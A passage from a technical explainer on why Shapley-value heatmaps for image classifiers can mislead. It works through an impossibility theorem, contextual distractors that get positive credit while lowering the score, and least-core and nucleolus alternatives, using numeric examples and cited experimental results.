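Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with one behaviour, that the user correctly identifies that behaviour. Sensitivity is defined the same way for the other behaviour. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. Because both measures describe the worst case across a class of models, the theorem does not prove that a heatmap for a particular trained network is as uninformative as a coin toss.

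Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three small-image datasets, changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and tested whether attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better. The image results are weak evidence about patches, because a small change to one pixel probably has hardly any effect, and the SHAP values came from blocking out groups of pixels.

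The theorem doesn't directly cover patch heatmaps either, since a patch in a Shapley game is only ever visible or hidden, but these heatmaps have a similar problem. The additive dog model and the original have the same heatmap, although hiding the head lowers the logit by 7 in one and by 11 in the other. A patch can also matter and still have a Shapley value of zero. This happens if it adds 3 to the model's score on a blank image and subtracts 3 when the only other patch is visible, because the two effects average to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

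The theorem therefore affects people who use a heatmap to predict the effect of a change or to conclude that a model doesn't use something. It is less of a problem for dividing up a score the model has already given, or for nearly additive models, which joint training may encourage. Switching to another method based on the usual axioms is unlikely to help, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that such methods tend to produce similar attributions.

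Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the change directly. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The paired KernelSHAP estimate above takes twice as many runs.

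*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another impossibility result: no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose one classifier relies on the logo in the first corner of the horse pictures, and a retrained copy relies on the logo in the second. A ranking that has to place one corner above the other must either change after retraining or be wrong for one of the networks. A heatmap can still be right about one network, but it may not show what another equally accurate network would use.

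### When a helpful patch does harm

A patch with a positive Shapley value can lower the score of the complete image. Suppose a red marker appears on many dog pictures and a few cat pictures, but never on bird pictures. On an otherwise blank image, the marker may count as weak evidence for a cat because it rules out a bird. Next to a complete cat, it may lower the "cat" logit because it suggests a dog. The table gives a cat image with these properties.

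| Visible patches | none | head | body | marker | head, body | head, marker | body, marker | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" logit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The marker adds 3 to the logit unless the head and body are both present, when it subtracts 3. Its Shapley value is (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1, and the head and the body get 4 each. The heatmap therefore shows the marker as evidence for a cat, although removing it would raise the logit from 9 to 12.

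Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call such a region a contextual distractor and propose a different way to divide the score, the least core. It also requires the attributions to sum to the score of the full image. But instead of averaging, it tries to give every coalition at least as much as that coalition scores on its own. If this is impossible, it allows each coalition to fall short by up to ε and chooses the smallest ε that works:

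minimise ε, such that (sum of xᵢ over the patches in S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

For the original dog image, the Shapley values already meet the requirement without any shortfall. For the cat, the head and the body score 12 together, but only 9 is available for all three patches. The smallest possible ε is 3. The marker then gets exactly 0, and the head and the body share the 9, with at least 4 each. The least core removes the marker's credit but does not give it −3, its effect on the complete image, because the marker's score of 3 on its own raises its value.

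### When is the least core lower?

Nagarajan and colleagues derive a lower bound for the gap between the two methods. Let r_j be the distractor's average effect when j of the m other patches are visible. Treated as one player, the distractor has a Shapley value equal to the plain average of r₀ to r_m. Its least-core value can be at most r_m + ε, since otherwise the rest of the image would fall short by more than ε. Subtracting gives:

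Shapley value − least-core value ≥ average of (r_j − r_m) − ε

For the cat, the three effects are 3, 3 and −3. They exceed the last effect by 6, 6 and 0, an average of 4. Subtracting ε = 3 leaves 1, which is the actual gap. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that the distractor's average effect never rises as more of the image appears, so none of these differences is negative. Even then, a positive gap is guaranteed only if ε is smaller than the average difference.

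The first experiment used a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base trained to recognise dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on all dogs and 30% of cats. The second was a search for natural distractors in ImageNet photographs, such as the fire in a picture of a stove. The table shows the average attribution per marker patch in the first experiment and per region in the second. The control regions also affect the prediction, but they don't switch from helpful to harmful.

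| Region and network | Shapley | Least core |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Marker, ViT-Base | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractor, ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 1.26 |
| Natural distractor, ViT-Base | 2.18 | 1.65 |
| Control region, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Control region, ViT-Base | 1.81 | 1.96 |

Shapley values gave more credit than the least core did to 82.5% of the 354 natural distractors for the ResNet and 80.6% of the 108 for the ViT. For the stove, adding the fire to one strong context lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire still had a Shapley attribution of 3.60, compared with a least-core attribution of 0.85.

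Nagarajan and colleagues selected these regions because they helped in weak contexts and harmed in strong ones, so the percentages don't apply to ImageNet images in general. Their experiments also don't quite test the theorem, because they enforced the least-core constraints only for a sample of coalitions in which each patch had an even chance of being visible. With 49 or 64 patches, this sample almost certainly omits the coalition the proof depends on, which shows everything except the distractor.

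Part of the difference may reflect how much weight each method gives to nearly complete images. When Nagarajan and colleagues shifted the weights of an averaging method towards larger coalitions, the gap for the marker fell from 0.457 to −0.145 on the ResNet and from 1.742 to −0.093 on the ViT.

In their companion paper, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) also show that many different attributions can satisfy the least core equally well. In their example, four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14. Two distractors add 5 each, but either one destroys a bonus of 60 that the useful players earn together.

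| Method | Useful players | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 |
| Least core, as the solver returned it | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 17.5 each | −10, −10 |
| Least core, nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 |

All three least-core solutions have the same largest shortfall, 30, compared with 56 for the Shapley values. But the solution returned by the solver gives one distractor positive credit, and the one with the smallest sum of squares hides the differences between the useful players. The nucleolus, which also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, preserves these differences. *Seeing Through Distractions* used the solution with the smallest sum of squares for the natural images.

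Kera and colleagues also found that sampling coalitions makes harmful players harder to identify, even when useful ones remain easy to find. Their method approximates the nucleolus with a smooth function that has a single solution, but it uses all coalitions, which is feasible for a dozen regions but not for 196 patches.

Whether a distractor should get less credit depends on what the user wants to know. A developer who wants to know if the network associates fire with stoves benefits from the high Shapley value, because the fire raises the score in many partial images. Someone who wants to know whether the fire helped in the complete photograph can hide it and rerun the model. The least core would be most useful for finding a harmful region that nobody suspects, but the experiments tested regions the researchers had already identified.

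### Where, but not what

A Shapley heatmap shows which part of the image provided the evidence, but not which property of that part the network used. Suppose one network recognises the dog's head by its brown fur and another by the shape of its ears. Hiding a patch removes its colour, texture and shape together, so both networks could give the same score to every coalition of patches in this photograph. They would then have the same Shapley heatmap, interaction indices, MoXI groups and least core, since all of these are computed from those scores.

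To tell the two networks apart, we have to change one property and keep the others, for example by colouring the head blue. If the "dog" logit falls sharply for one network and stays the same for the other, only the first depends on the fur's colour. We could also make the head's colour, texture and shape the players, and eight versions of the photograph would then be enough for exact Shapley values. But fur without its natural colour still needs some colour, so the result would again depend on the replacement we choose.
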